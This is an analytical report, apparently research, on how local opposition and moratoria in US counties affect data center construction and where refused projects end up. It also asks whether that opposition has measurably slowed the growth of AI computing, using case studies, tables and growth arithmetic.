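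Two other factors could make restrictions look more effective than they are. Counties may be more likely to adopt a restriction where a project already has trouble with money or power. Little time has also passed since the announcements, and only 15 of the 110 had a full year of follow-up, so a project that hasn't started may only be late.

### A puzzle about organized opposition

Miklian expected the largest drop in construction where residents had organized before the council acted. He found the reverse.

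| Projects | Number | Started by October 2026 | Difference from projects with no early restriction, after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No early restriction | 788 | 370 (47%) | |
| Early restriction, opposition recorded first | 71 | 17 (24%) | 1.4 points fewer |
| Early restriction, no opposition recorded first | 39 | 1 (3%) | 20.2 points fewer |

The two restricted groups differ by 18.8 points, with an interval from 6.7 to 31.1, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The 39 projects in the last row account for nearly all of the overall estimate of nine fewer starts.

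Miklian suggests that a permit application gives residents something concrete to organize against, but also means that a moratorium on new applications won't cover the project. Opposition would then be a sign that a project is already well advanced, like the two that Birmingham, Alabama, exempted from its moratorium. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude that residents do better by keeping quiet.

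Missing records are another possible explanation. "No opposition recorded" means only that none of four sources had an entry for the county before the restriction. A small project in a place with little news coverage could have faced opposition that nobody reported, and its construction might also have gone unrecorded. Only one of the 39 projects had a recorded start, so even three or four missed starts would shrink the gap considerably.

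### Cancellations that came first

Developers canceled 24 of the 110 projects with an early restriction, or 22 percent, compared with 71 of the other 788, or 9 percent. This difference is not strong evidence that restrictions cause cancellations, because the restriction came first in only eight of the 24 cases. The cancellation came first in ten, and both came in the same month in the other six.

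Without the ten projects cancelled before the restriction, 14 out of 100 were cancelled. Leaving out the six cancelled in the same month as the restriction gives eight out of 94, or 9 percent, the same rate as for the other 788 projects. The true number cancelled after a restriction may be even lower, because nine of the cancellation dates are those of the reports that documented them, which could have appeared later. However, the other 788 projects were generally older, so they had more time to fail.

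Local opposition can cause a cancellation even when a formal restriction comes later. For example, residents may pressure a developer into withdrawing before the council adopts a moratorium to keep out the next developer. The ten cases are therefore evidence that the restrictions didn't stop those projects, but opposition may still have done so.

### Claims that go beyond the estimates

Several of Miklian's conclusions are stronger than his results. For example, he writes in his introduction that restrictions adopted in the first six months are more likely to halt construction than later ones. But he compared projects that had an early restriction with all other projects, not just those restricted later. Most of those other projects may have had no restriction, and the difference between the two groups was not statistically clear.

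He describes "a strong proximity spillover effect" between counties in his abstract, but in the body of the paper he calls the test for neighboring counties inconclusive. "Inconclusive" is the better description because the result is based on five adoptions.

He also concludes that citizens are more likely to succeed where local media are strong. But counties adopted restrictions at about the same rate whether or not local media covered a project, and his analysis of construction doesn't include the media.

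He writes that opponents have stopped or relocated "hundreds of projects." But his 898 dated projects include 95 cancellations from all causes, and he didn't track whether developers moved to other sites. He is more cautious when discussing the study's limitations, noting that it will take longer follow-up to distinguish abandoned projects from relocated ones.

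## Do refused projects get built somewhere else?

Some refused data centers do get built elsewhere, but nobody has traced enough of them to say how many. In several of the best-documented cases, the developer kept the same land or moved within the same area, and the project was delayed by between a month and about a year and a half. There is much less evidence that refused projects move to poorer towns or to states more favorable to data centers. Texas, the most obvious destination, became less favorable in 2026.

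### Why a refusal might only move a project

A company that wants more computing power for AI rarely needs to build it in a particular county. If one county refuses, the company can build at its next-best site. The country ends up with less computing power only if that site is smaller, opens later or costs so much that the company builds less. If the next-best site is nearly as good, the refusal mostly changes which community has the data center nearby.

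Developers also pursue more sites than they intend to use. Some of the requests to AEP Ohio that never became contracts probably covered alternative sites for the same data center. A developer that loses one site may already be pursuing another.

Electricity is usually the biggest obstacle to moving. The utility's study covers one location, so a developer that moves far away generally has to apply again and wait behind earlier applicants. The new site also needs fiber-optic cable, a few hundred acres for sale, and either zoning that allows a data center or a council willing to change the zoning. A developer that stays nearby can keep some of its earlier work, which may be why developers often try the same area again. Google withdrew from Franklin Township, Indiana, before the vote, which preserved its right to refile after three months instead of a year, according to Gutierrez.

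Moving should also get harder as more places refuse. When Tract withdrew from a site in Arizona in April 2024, hardly any local governments in the country restricted data centers. By October 2026, there were restrictions in 445 counties. Developers presumably try their best sites first, so the sites left over will tend to be worse.

### What happened to six projects

The table shows where six refused, withdrawn or overturned projects stood in early December 2026. They are well-documented cases, not a representative sample.

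| Project | What happened next | Outcome | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tract, near Buckeye, Arizona | Withdrew in April 2024, then announced a similar project in the same area | Moved | A few months until the new announcement |
| DC Blox, near Richmond, Virginia | Withdrew in November 2024, then proposed a smaller building on part of the site | Redesigned | About three months until the new proposal |
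| Project Blue, near Tucson, Arizona | City refused in August 2025; now under construction on the same land | Redesigned and delayed | Up to about a year and a half |
| Related Digital, Saline Township, Michigan | Township refused in September 2025, then settled a lawsuit in October | Delayed | About a month |
| Microsoft, Caledonia, Wisconsin | Withdrew in October 2025; Microsoft's other sites nearby continue | Abandoned at this site | Unclear whether Microsoft lost any |
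| Digital Gateway, Prince William County, Virginia | Court voided the rezonings in August 2025; project withdrawn in 2026 | Abandoned | Whole project |

Only Tract's project clearly moved, and it stayed in the Phoenix area. But long-distance moves are probably more common than this group suggests, because local reporters keep following a project that returns to the same county but have little way of knowing if a company puts the computing in another state under another project name.

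### Microsoft in Wisconsin

Microsoft wanted to build a data center on 244 acres in Caledonia, a village in Racine County. About 40 people spoke against the plan at a commission meeting, and in October 2025 the company dropped the site. It promised to work with local leaders "to identify a site that aligns with community priorities," Wisconsin Public Radio reported. Tom's Hardware took this to mean that Microsoft still hoped to build the project, called Nova, somewhere around Racine County.

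Microsoft had two other sites nearby that are easy to mistake for replacements. One is its Fairwater campus in Mount Pleasant, just south of Caledonia. In January 2026, three months after the withdrawal, the village board unanimously approved plans for 15 more data centers there, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Mount Pleasant Approves Site Plans for 15 Microsoft Data Centers* (2026). FOX6's *Mount Pleasant advances Microsoft expansion project with little opposition* reported that few residents objected, and that officials thought this might be because the village had long ago set the land aside for heavy industry and put in the infrastructure.

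In October 2026 Microsoft revised its plan from nine of those buildings to seven larger ones, which would raise the total floor space from about 5.2 to 5.8 million square feet. *Microsoft Shrinks Data Center Count, Grows Footprint In Mount Pleasant* (Casey, 2026) quotes the company as saying the change would let it use the capacity sooner. The extra space could hold some of the computers once meant for Caledonia, but the total includes offices and guardhouses, and the revision could equally be an ordinary design change.

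The other site is in Kenosha, about eight miles from the Mount Pleasant campus. Microsoft announced in early 2025 that it had bought around 240 acres there, well before it gave up on Caledonia, so it can't have bought the land as a substitute. The Kenosha project also faces opposition. *Kenosha Residents Seek Pause On Microsoft Data Center Plan* (Casey, 2026) reported in August that residents were asking for a moratorium and that the company still had to complete the city's site plan process.

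It is hard to identify any computing power that Microsoft has lost so far. Microsoft (2026) announced in June that the first Mount Pleasant facility was fully operational, ahead of schedule, and that the second should be finished in 2028. Caledonia would have added to the total only if land limited Microsoft's growth in the area. Microsoft has room for 15 more data centers on a campus it already owns, so its growth is more likely to be limited by electricity, chips or construction workers. The loss of Caledonia could begin to matter if Microsoft fills that campus and still wants more.

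### Project Blue

Tucson's refusal changed the design of Project Blue but not its location. The developer, Beale Infrastructure, planned a $3.6 billion first phase on 290 acres at the city's southeastern edge. It wanted Tucson to annex the land and supply the water. In August 2025 the city council voted unanimously against any involvement, according to the Arizona Daily Star.

The council could refuse water and annexation, but it couldn't refuse the building. The land was outside the city, and Pima County's supervisors had already approved a rezoning that allows data centers in June, according to the City of Tucson's *Project Blue* information page. Beale went ahead under the county's rules:

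- August 2025: Beale and the local electric utility ask state regulators to approve a power agreement, with supply starting in May 2027, AZ Luminaria (2025) reports.
- November 2025: Beale Infrastructure (2025) announces an air-cooled design that will use no water for cooling.
- December 2025: regulators approve the power agreement 4 to 1, according to Axios' *Controversial Project Blue data center nears final OK from Pima County* (2025).
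- April 2026: site work begins, as Schutte (2026), in *Site Work Begins at Project Blue Data Center Near Houghton and I-10*, reports.
- December 2026: Beale says it could complete the first phase by the end of 2028, according to Kunichoff (2026), in *Project Blue aims for 2028 finish as data center proposals multiply*.

If Beale had meant to open as soon as the power arrived in May 2027, opening at the end of 2028 would be about 19 months late, or less if it had planned to finish the buildings later. The council may not have caused all of the delay. The change in cooling apparently led Amazon, the expected tenant, to leave, according to Construction Reporter's *Giant Project Blue Project in Arizona Moving Forward, But Perhaps Without Amazon*. If so, Amazon may have put its computers somewhere else while Beale built for another customer. A tracker of building projects can't detect such a move,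 because the building stays where it was.

Opponents did keep the data center from using city water, but the owner of its wells has permits to pump about 31 million gallons of groundwater a year. The switch to air cooling may also have shifted some of the burden from Tucson's water supply to the electric grid.

Beale has also proposed a campus of about 600 acres in Marana, northwest of Tucson, AZBEX reported. This is more likely an additional project than a replacement for Project Blue, because Beale proposed it while still pursuing Project Blue. When the council was still considering a draft agreement, Tucson's information page had already mentioned a second site and studies of a third, outside the city limits. Kunichoff reports that the argument over data centers has since moved to Marana, Sahuarita and Cochise County.

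### Tract and the counting of returned projects

A count of cancellations can include a project that mostly moved, as Tract's did after its withdrawal. Gutierrez counts the original $14 billion proposal as blocked and omits the later one nearby. That is reasonable in a list of refusals, but it means the list overstates how much construction the Phoenix area lost.

Gutierrez classes three of his 46 projects, or about 7 percent, as withdrawn and revised, including Project Blue. In East Whiteland, Pennsylvania, a proposal for 1.7 million square feet advanced after the developer cut it to 1.5 million. The share that survived in some form must be higher, because Tract's project is not one of the three and 14 others were only stalled. Gutierrez did not follow every developer to its next site, so the exact share is unknown.

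### Texas and Florida

If refused projects were going to friendlier states, many would probably go to Texas. According to studies and reporting cited in *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (Bickerton, 2026), Texas has more operating data centers than any state except Virginia, and about a quarter of the country's planned AI construction. Heatmap found no Texas projects canceled because of local protest in 2025. Gutierrez lists five in Texas through mid-May 2026, compared with 11 in Virginia and seven in Indiana.

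The two Texas counts are compatible because Gutierrez's count covers a longer period and includes stalled projects. Counts can also differ depending on which date they use for a refusal. In August 2025, the San Marcos data center fell short of the supermajority it needed from the city council, but its final refusal came in 2026.

Five is still a small number for a state where developers plan at least 248 data centers, according to The Texas Tribune's *Energy* page. But that may be due more to weak local legal powers than to a lack of opposition. Nearly half of the data centers would be outside city limits, where Texas counties have little authority over development. Officials in one small county with eight proposed data centers said they couldn't stop them.

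State and local politics changed quickly in 2026. In May, Hill County, south of Dallas, adopted what was apparently the first county moratorium in Texas (Insurance Journal, *Dallas Exurb Hits Pause on Data Centers in Rare Texas Rebuke*, 2026). It later replaced the moratorium with a checklist of requirements for developers. Governor Greg Abbott paused new grid connections in August and extended the pause to environmental permits on September 21 (Cobler, *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers*, 2026). The permit pause was to last until the state finished auditing data centers' energy and water use (Texas Public Radio, *Gov. Abbott orders TCEQ to pause environmental permits for data centers*, 2026).

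It is uncertain how much Abbott's pause slowed construction. *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds* (Baddour, 2026) reports that two watchdog groups, FracTracker and Public Citizen, found 35 permitting actions by Texas regulators in the weeks after he ordered it. These may represent fewer than 35 data centers, since one project can need several permits. The state's environmental agency said it was following the order, according to *Watchdog group criticizes TCEQ for advancing data center permits* (Foxhall, 2026).

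In November, Abbott lost to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised an "immediate moratorium on data centers" until the legislature passes new protections. The legislature meets in January. A strict and lasting moratorium would be a much harder test of whether refused projects can move elsewhere than any county's refusal. If Texas has a quarter of the country's planned construction and all of it had to move to other states, those states would have to build a third more than they now plan.

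Some Texas towns still want data centers. Lacy Lakeview, near Waco, hopes that one will pay for repairs to its streets and pipes. Companies have put $340 million into rural Texas projects to improve their reputations, according to The Texas Tribune's *Data Centers in Texas* page. Texas has become less welcoming at the state level and more divided locally, but it is too early to tell whether developers are leaving.

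There is less evidence on Florida. A state law now protects local governments' power to refuse data centers, and Gutierrez's list of stopped or stalled projects includes Florida. Both suggest that developers can no longer count on easy approval there, but neither shows how many developers have gone elsewhere.

### Who is left to host

Senator Martin Heinrich argued against a moratorium, saying data centers would move to the communities least able to resist them. The main evidence comes from Gutierrez, who examined the population within three miles of each of the 46 projects in his study. He found that most of these communities were close to the national middle in income and racial makeup.

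| Measure, within three miles of the site | Projects out of 46 |
|---|---|
| Smaller share of low-income residents than the median US neighborhood | 28 |
| Smaller share of people of color than the median | 21 |
| Both of the above | 15 |
| Above the national middle on both measures | 13 |
| In the top fifth of the country for people of color | 4 |
| In the top fifth for low-income residents | 2 |

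Median household income around the sites was about $82,000, compared with $77,000 nationally. Gutierrez concludes that the poorer and more racially diverse communities most exposed to pollution are "almost entirely absent from the record of successful opposition." In the table, 25 of the 46 successful communities had at least as large a share of people of color as the median neighborhood, which doesn't support his summary's description of them as slightly whiter than average.

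The finding about the poorest communities is stronger, but his method exaggerates it. About nine of 46 randomly chosen neighborhoods would be in the top fifth on each measure, and he found four on one and two on the other. But each of his figures is the median of all the census areas that touch a three-mile circle, which often includes both rich and poor neighborhoods. Fewer than nine circles would therefore reach the top fifth even if opposition were equally successful everywhere.

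One of the two low-income communities is the area around Project Blue, which is under construction. The other is in Pittsylvania County, Virginia, where the supervisors rejected Balico's data centers and gas plant. That leaves the Pittsylvania community as the only one in the top fifth for low income that has kept its data center out.

This still doesn't show that refused projects move to poor communities. Gutierrez studied only projects that opponents stopped or stalled, so his data don't cover where developers proposed to build overall. If only 4 percent of all proposals were in very low-income areas, we would expect about two of the 46 refusals to be there. Poorer communities might also approve more projects because they want the tax revenue, or fail more often to stop them because they have fewer lawyers and established civic groups. Gutierrez favors an explanation like the last one but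 makes no causal claim. In any of these cases, poor communities could end up with more data centers even if no refused project moved there.

### Singapore and Johor

The best-known foreign case is Singapore, which stopped approving new data centers in 2019 because they used so much of its limited land and electricity. It began accepting applications again in 2022, under stricter efficiency rules, and in 2023 it awarded about 80 megawatts of new capacity to four operators. The government put the country's total data center capacity at more than 1.4 gigawatts in 2024.

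Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait from Singapore, had about 10 megawatts of data center capacity in 2021, by industry estimates. In its 2024 index, the research firm DC Byte put the total for Johor Bahru, the state capital, at 1.6 gigawatts, most of it still under construction, committed or in early planning.

The pause very likely pushed some projects across the strait to Johor, which has cheaper land and power and is close enough to serve Singapore's customers with little delay. But Johor's growth is too large for the pause alone to explain. Even if Singapore would otherwise have added 150 megawatts a year, that would be 450 megawatts over three years, less than a third of Johor Bahru's total. Worldwide demand for AI rose at the same time, and Johor would have attracted some of it anyway.

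Two years into Singapore's pause, neighboring Johor still had almost no data centers, so it wasn't an immediate substitute, though the pandemic may also have slowed construction. For the United States, the case is good evidence that a long refusal in one place can help create a new market next door. It is weaker evidence about what happens when hundreds of places refuse at once, because Johor was eager to build.

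### What a proper test would need

To measure relocation, researchers would have to trace each refused project to the site where its computing ended up, if anywhere. Comparing counties, as Miklian did when he estimated that early restrictions may slightly reduce construction starts, isn't enough. If a developer moves a project from a restricted county to an unrestricted one, the restricted group loses a start and the unrestricted group gains one, so the gap between them widens even though the national total stays the same.

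Researchers would need to follow the tenant as well as the developer, since Amazon's computers and Beale's building may have ended up in different places. They would also need to know which sites the company was already planning before the refusal, or they could wrongly count Microsoft's land in Kenosha as a replacement for Caledonia. Finally, they would need the megawatts and opening dates of the original project, its replacement, and similar projects that won approval, because approved projects often open late too.

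Much of the information needed to trace refused projects is confidential. Utilities, for example, don't usually reveal who has asked for power. Satellite images and permits can identify the largest sites once construction starts, but most of the refusals have come since the middle of 2025, so any replacement projects may not have reached that stage. Project Blue didn't have to find new land, yet its first phase may not be complete until the end of 2028.

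## Has opposition slowed the total growth of AI computing?

Opposition had not visibly slowed the total growth of AI computing by early December 2026. Chip sales, construction and company spending were all still growing fast. This growth is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the data centers that opened in 2026 got their permits before local restrictions surged. If opposition does greatly reduce the amount of computing power that gets built, most of the reduction should appear from about 2028.

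### Chips sold worldwide

The broadest measure comes from Epoch AI, which estimates the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter. Since 2024 that amount has doubled about every nine months, or grown 2.5-fold a year. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold, during the rush that followed ChatGPT and Nvidia's H100 chip. Opposition can't explain the slowdown after 2023, because local restrictions were rare before 2025. Growth may have slowed a little more since 2024, but the change isn't statistically significant. It could also reflect a lull between chip generations, because Nvidia had not recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of its July quarter.

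Chip sales are a poor way to detect the effect of local refusals, though. A chip counts as sold whether it is running in a data center or sitting in a warehouse waiting for a building with power. The count is also global, so it stays the same if a chip meant for Indiana goes to Malaysia. Opposition would lower it only if buyers ordered fewer chips because they expected to run out of places to put them. There was little sign of this in 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the total computing power of the TPUs shipped by Broadcom, which makes these AI chips with Google, doubled between the second and third quarters.

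The largest sites have grown as well. Epoch AI found that the record for computing power at a single AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. This growth has continued even though the largest sites are the hardest to hide and draw the most power, which might make them the easiest for opponents to stop. A new record takes only one site, so the record would keep rising even if residents defeated most of the other large proposals.

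### Construction and spending in the United States

Measures of buildings are closer to what opponents can affect. Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026) bases its forecast on permits, company announcements and satellite images. The real estate firm JLL tracks construction across North America. GlobeSt (2026) reported JLL's figures for the end of 2025, and Steele's *Data center demand exceeds expectations* (2026) reported those for the middle of 2026. JLL's competitor CBRE covers eight established markets, such as Northern Virginia and Phoenix. Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) adds up capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft.

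| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| US capacity completed (Goldman Sachs) | 6.4 GW in 2024 | 8.5 GW in 2025 |
| Under construction, North America (JLL) | over 35 GW, end of 2025 | 66 GW, mid-2026 |
| Under construction, eight main markets (CBRE) | about 6.0 GW, end of 2025 | 7.5 GW, mid-2026 |
| Capital spending by four companies (Fitzgerald) | about $114 billion, third quarter of 2025 | over $210 billion, third quarter of 2026 |

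JLL's total is almost nine times CBRE's, partly because JLL includes 28 gigawatts that companies are building for their own use. JLL also covers what it calls frontier markets, which include West Texas, Ohio, Louisiana and the Carolinas and account for 77 percent of the capacity under development. Development can therefore slow in Northern Virginia while it booms nationally.

CBRE's figures show one slowdown, in 2025, when the capacity under construction in its eight markets fell about 6 percent, from 6,350 megawatts to about 5,990. GlobeSt (2026) reported that this was the first national decline since 2020 and that CBRE attributed it to longer waits for permits, zoning approvals and power. CBRE's August report, *North American Data Center Demand Continues to Outpace Supply* (2026), mentions only power-related delays. After the 2025 decline, capacity under construction rose 25 percent in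 six months to a record.

CBRE says land and permitting held back construction in Northern Virginia, an important market. Construction there grew only 16.5 percent, while Atlanta's grew 52.3 percent and overtook it. Virginia also has the most projects on Gutierrez's list of those that opponents stopped or stalled. Even so, S&P Global (2026) forecasts that data centers' demand for utility power in Virginia will rise 27.7 percent in 2026, compared with 35.9 percent in Texas.

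The four companies in Fitzgerald's tally expect to spend still more in 2026, between $720 billion and $740 billion. Google told investors that its spending would "increase significantly" in 2027, and Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more." Spending is an imperfect guide to computing power because it also rises when chips, labor or equipment get more expensive. Opposition could raise spending if developers have to pay for power plants and water works to win approval.

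If local opposition were limiting the biggest companies, they might be expected to tell their investors. Microsoft listed it among its business risks in October 2025, but a company can list a risk that hasn't yet affected it. A year later, Microsoft cut its planned 2026 spending by about 3 percent, from $175 billion to $170 billion, because of delayed "third party capacity deliveries," meaning that other companies' data centers were late. In that explanation, Microsoft didn't say why they were late. It was the only one of the four to cut its forecast that quarter.

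### Late compared with what?

The most quoted evidence of a slowdown is a February 2026 forecast by Sightline Climate (2026), which sells data on energy projects. The company estimated that 30 to 50 percent of the large data center capacity planned worldwide for 2026 would not open by the end of the year. Developers had scheduled at least 16 gigawatts across about 140 projects. Only about 5 gigawatts was under construction, and the other 11 showed no sign of it, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026).

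Even that forecast implies that more capacity would open than in 2025, when Sightline counted a record of nearly 6 gigawatts. If half of the 16 gigawatts were late, 8 gigawatts would still open, a third more than in 2025. If 30 percent were late, about 11 gigawatts would open, almost double the 2025 total. Many data centers can open late while total capacity grows quickly, because the schedules are so ambitious.

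Data centers also often opened late in the past. Goldman Sachs found that historically about 72 percent of those due within a year opened on time. It expects about 60 percent of the capacity due over the next year to open on time, and about half of the capacity due over the next two years. If the historical and one-year figures are comparable, the late share rises from about 28 to 40 percent. Only those extra 12 points could be due to something that has recently got worse, such as opposition, a shortage of transformers or developers' overconfidence.

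SemiAnalysis thinks Sightline's estimate is far too pessimistic. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) reports that in six months the firm changed its forecast of what large technology companies would build for themselves in North America by the end of 2026 by only about 1 percent. Its forecast for data centers that developers lease to others changed by less than 5 percent. The paper also reports that just two companies had more than 5 gigawatts under construction, as much as Sightline counted in the whole country.

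Much of the disagreement is about which planned projects to count. Sightline starts from what developers announce, while SemiAnalysis leaves out announcements it considers unrealistic. One company announced a 5-gigawatt campus with 300 megawatts due in 2026, but satellite images showed no physical progress. Sightline's method would count those 300 megawatts as late, while SemiAnalysis would have left them out of its forecast. SemiAnalysis sells its forecasts, but its approach is better suited to measuring how much opposition has slowed growth, because opposition to a project that was never going to open in 2026 can't have reduced that year's computing power.

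The total capacity added in 2026 won't be clear until analysts have counted the data centers that opened late in the year. Goldman Sachs counted 2.2 gigawatts of new US capacity in the first quarter and forecast another 11.5 by December. The total would be 13.7 gigawatts, about 60 percent more than in 2025, but reaching it would require an average of almost 4 gigawatts in each remaining quarter. In late September, Martucci (2026) reported that shortages of skilled workers and equipment, along with local opposition, were threatening even high-profile projects (*The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*). That report and Microsoft's cut in October suggest that a fair amount of capacity slipped into 2027. Still, 2026 would fall short of 2025 only if the last three quarters added less than 6.3 gigawatts, little more than half of the 11.5 forecast.

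### Development times that haven't fallen

BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, measured how long data centers take to go from an early plan to a firm commitment, then to construction, and then to opening, and found that these times had not changed. Helen Kou, who leads its US power research, told Latitude Media that the firm had expected them to fall significantly, given how much money and invention had gone into building faster. Developers blamed local hurdles, such as permitting, and constraints on connecting to the grid.

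This could mean that opposition has offset time saved elsewhere, delaying projects by months even though they take no longer than before. Longer waits for transformers could also have offset those savings, as could the growing size of projects, since a larger campus needs more of everything. The finding is good evidence that opposition had not already made the average project much slower than before, but only weak evidence of how fast projects would have been without opposition.

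### Opposition and the other constraints

Data center developers face at least five other constraints, and most of them have better evidence behind them than local opposition does:

- Power. About 600 gigawatts of proposed US projects are still looking for electricity, and only 183 have signed agreements with utilities, according to Business Report's *The US data center boom isn’t dying*, which calls power the biggest obstacle. Knuhtsen and colleagues put the wait for a grid connection at 7 to 10 years in several metropolitan areas.
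- Equipment. The transformers that connect power plants to the grid take more than three years to arrive on average. One part that large transformers can't do without takes three to five years.
- Labor. Goldman Sachs names shortages of workers and supplies as the most common causes of delay. Data Center Frontier's *Reports*, a roundup of industry research from August 2026, describes a worsening shortage of electrical workers.
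- Chips. In 2025, production of AI chips was limited by memory and by advanced packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory, according to Epoch AI.
- Money. Free cash flow, which is what a company has left after running costs and capital spending, fell 70 percent in a year across Fitzgerald's four companies. In the third quarter of 2026 it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta.

Some prominent delays appear to have had little to do with opposition from neighbors. The developer DataOne is building a campus in New Jersey for Nebius, and the first 50 megawatts were supposed to be ready in four months. They took 10 or 11 because suppliers delivered late and the cooling and electrical systems took longer to install than the building took to construct. In December 2025 Oracle delayed several data centers for OpenAI from 2027 to 2028, according to MEED's *Big Tech struggles to deliver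 data centre promises*. The same article describes a project in Kenya that stalled because Microsoft and its partner could not agree with the government on payment guarantees.

How much computing a local refusal prevents depends on which resource is scarcest. Suppose a company can get chips for 500 megawatts this year and has 600 megawatts of powered buildings. Losing a 100-megawatt building would not reduce its computing. If it has chips for 600 megawatts but buildings for only 500, losing the same building would reduce its computing by 100 megawatts. The industry seems to have moved toward the second situation. Steele puts the vacancy rate at 1 percent and reports that most tenants looking for space in mid-2026 were signing contracts for 2028. A refusal in 2026 therefore probably prevented more computing than one in 2024, provided that the project had power.

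Most refused projects were still at an early stage. Knuhtsen and colleagues found no data centers, only early-stage proposals, in the four Indiana counties they knew had moratoria. Maine, whose governor vetoed a statewide pause, had less than 5 megawatts planned. They think opposition often stops speculative rezonings but rarely slows a project that has money, equipment and construction crews. Lenders seem to agree, at least about projects with a tenant. According to CBRE, Related Digital and Blackstone raised $16 billion in construction financing for a campus in Saline Township, Michigan, that the township board had originally refused.

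### A case where the causes overlap

When opposition slows an advanced project, the delay can look like a power supply problem. Knuhtsen and colleagues describe a campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, that STACK Infrastructure is developing for Oracle as part of Stargate, the data center program of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. The plan was to run the campus on two on-site gas power plants. Each permit application listed nitrogen oxide emissions just below the 250 tons a year that would have required a stricter permit.

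State officials doubted that the plants could stay under the limit. In March 2026, after about 7,155 public comments, they ordered a hearing and postponed their decision from April to July. Oracle withdrew the turbines in April and applied to use fuel cells, which would emit about 37 tons. But fuel cells also need gas, and the site had no pipeline. The state's land office had already refused to let one cross state land, and environmental groups had asked to take part in the federal proceeding. In May, federal regulators opened a full review of the route.

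Oracle told investors in June that it would deliver the campus in the first half of 2027, but SemiAnalysis expects the first power in 2029. An analyst could reasonably blame the two-year difference on the missing pipeline, the weak permit application or the organized opponents, who slowed each step. These causes are hard to separate, because the developer would have needed a pipeline even without opposition, and that need gave opponents one more thing to contest.

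This overlap is one reason there is no good estimate of how much delay is due to each cause. Latitude Media (2026) reported that Sightline calls community resistance "a true material driver of attrition" but lists it alongside power constraints and equipment shortages without dividing the delay among them. CBRE considers power the most decisive factor in where companies build, yet considers local approval just as critical in choosing a site. These are informed judgments about what developers worry about, but they can't be used to estimate how many gigawatts each cause has delayed.

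### What a shortfall would cost in time

Because AI computing grows so quickly, even a large shortfall puts the industry back by only a few months. The calculations in this section are illustrations, not estimates of what opposition has done. If computing power doubles every nine months and a one-off loss leaves it a fraction *s* below where it would have been, the delay in months is:

$$9 \times \log_2\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)$$

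| One-off shortfall | Delay |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.7 months |
| 10% | 1.4 months |
| 30% | 4.6 months |
| 50% | 9 months |

A lasting change in the growth rate matters much more. If computing power doubles every nine months, it grows sixteenfold in three years. If the doubling time lengthens to twelve months, it grows only eightfold in that time and reaches sixteenfold a year late, and the gap keeps widening. To have this kind of effect, opposition would have to stop more capacity each year, because the industry adds more each year.

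Delays slow growth less than cancellations do. If opponents delayed a fifth of each year's new capacity by exactly one year, the industry would lose 20 percent of this year's additions but gain the delayed fifth of last year's. Because last year's additions were 2.5 times smaller, that fifth equals 8 percent of this year's. The net loss would be 12 percent, or about 1.7 months of growth. The loss would be smaller if the late buildings opened with newer, more efficient chips.

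The same formula can roughly estimate the delay caused by the projects that opponents have defeated. Heatmap Pro's counts for January 2025 through March 2026 include at least 8.2 gigawatts of canceled projects. Goldman Sachs expects the United States to have about 95 gigawatts of data centers at the end of 2027. If every canceled project would have opened by then, and no company replaced any of them elsewhere, the cancellations would lower total capacity by about 8 percent, a delay of about one month. If only half of the 95 gigawatts is for AI, and all the canceled projects were for AI, the delay in AI capacity would be about two months.

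Both assumptions about the canceled projects exaggerate the loss. But the count stops in March 2026, so it leaves out the sharp rise in cancellations after that.

A shortfall also causes a shorter delay if the industry is getting more work out of each chip. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity for agentic inference (running AI models that carry out tasks over many steps) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. At the faster rate, capacity doubles in about five and a half months, and a 10 percent shortfall delays growth by less than one month. The percentage lost is the same at either rate, so faster growth does not help a company that has lost sites compete with a rival that has lost none.

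An effect of this size would be almost impossible to see in the national total. Goldman Sachs expects US capacity to more than double in two years, from about 45 gigawatts to 95. In *Synergy Reports that U.S. Data Center Capacity Will Continue to Balloon* (2026), Synergy Research Group expects it to double in three years, despite obstacles including public opinion. At Synergy's pace, 45 gigawatts would grow to about 71 in two years. The two forecasts therefore differ by 24 gigawatts, about three times the capacity in Heatmap Pro's counts, so the whole effect could go unnoticed in a total that falls between them.

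### Why most of the effect would come later

A data center typically takes 18 to 24 months to build once the developer has its permits, according to Goldman Sachs. One that opens in December 2026 would therefore have had its permits between December 2024 and June 2025. Most local restrictions came in 2026, too late to affect it. Planning starts even earlier. Sightline's researchers think developers planned the projects due in 2025 two or three years before, and SemiAnalysis notes that it can take more than four years from buying land to opening a data center.

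By the same arithmetic, if a council refused a project in July 2026 that was otherwise ready for its permits, the loss would appear between January and July 2028, when the project would have opened. Goldman Sachs thinks heavy spending could shorten construction to as little as a year, which would bring the earliest losses forward to the middle of 2027. Most refused projects still needed a rezoning, a power contract or both, so those losses would appear later.

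The record construction figures of mid-2026 don't rule out such a loss, because most of the 66 gigawatts under construction must have received approval before the restrictions spread. Business Report notes that developers usually finish once they break ground, so this capacity will probably keep the total growing through 2027 whatever happens at zoning hearings. A slowdown would appear first in new proposals, then in construction starts, and last in openings.

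Proposals for new data centers have weakened somewhat in North America. Wood Mackenzie's *Newly added US data center capacity slows down considerably in Q4 2025* reports that developers added 25 gigawatts of projects to the US pipeline in the fourth quarter of 2025, half as much as in the third. The energy consultancy took this as a sign that conditions for development were challenging and that developers were focusing on projects they already had. In the first half of 2026, companies worldwide proposed giant data centers at about the record pace of 2025, but North America's share of the proposed power fell from 80 to 64 percent, according to Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers* (2026). If the worldwide pace was exactly the same, the power proposed in North America fell by a fifth.

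Developers may be avoiding opposition in the US, but they may also be avoiding waits for power there or finding more customers in Europe and the Middle East. The US pipeline of proposed data centers is also large enough to shrink for some time before construction does. It held 241 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and developers were actively working on only about a third of that. Fewer proposals will reduce computing power only if developers run out of sites that have both electricity and a local government willing to approve them.

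## Could local opposition be used deliberately to slow AI development?

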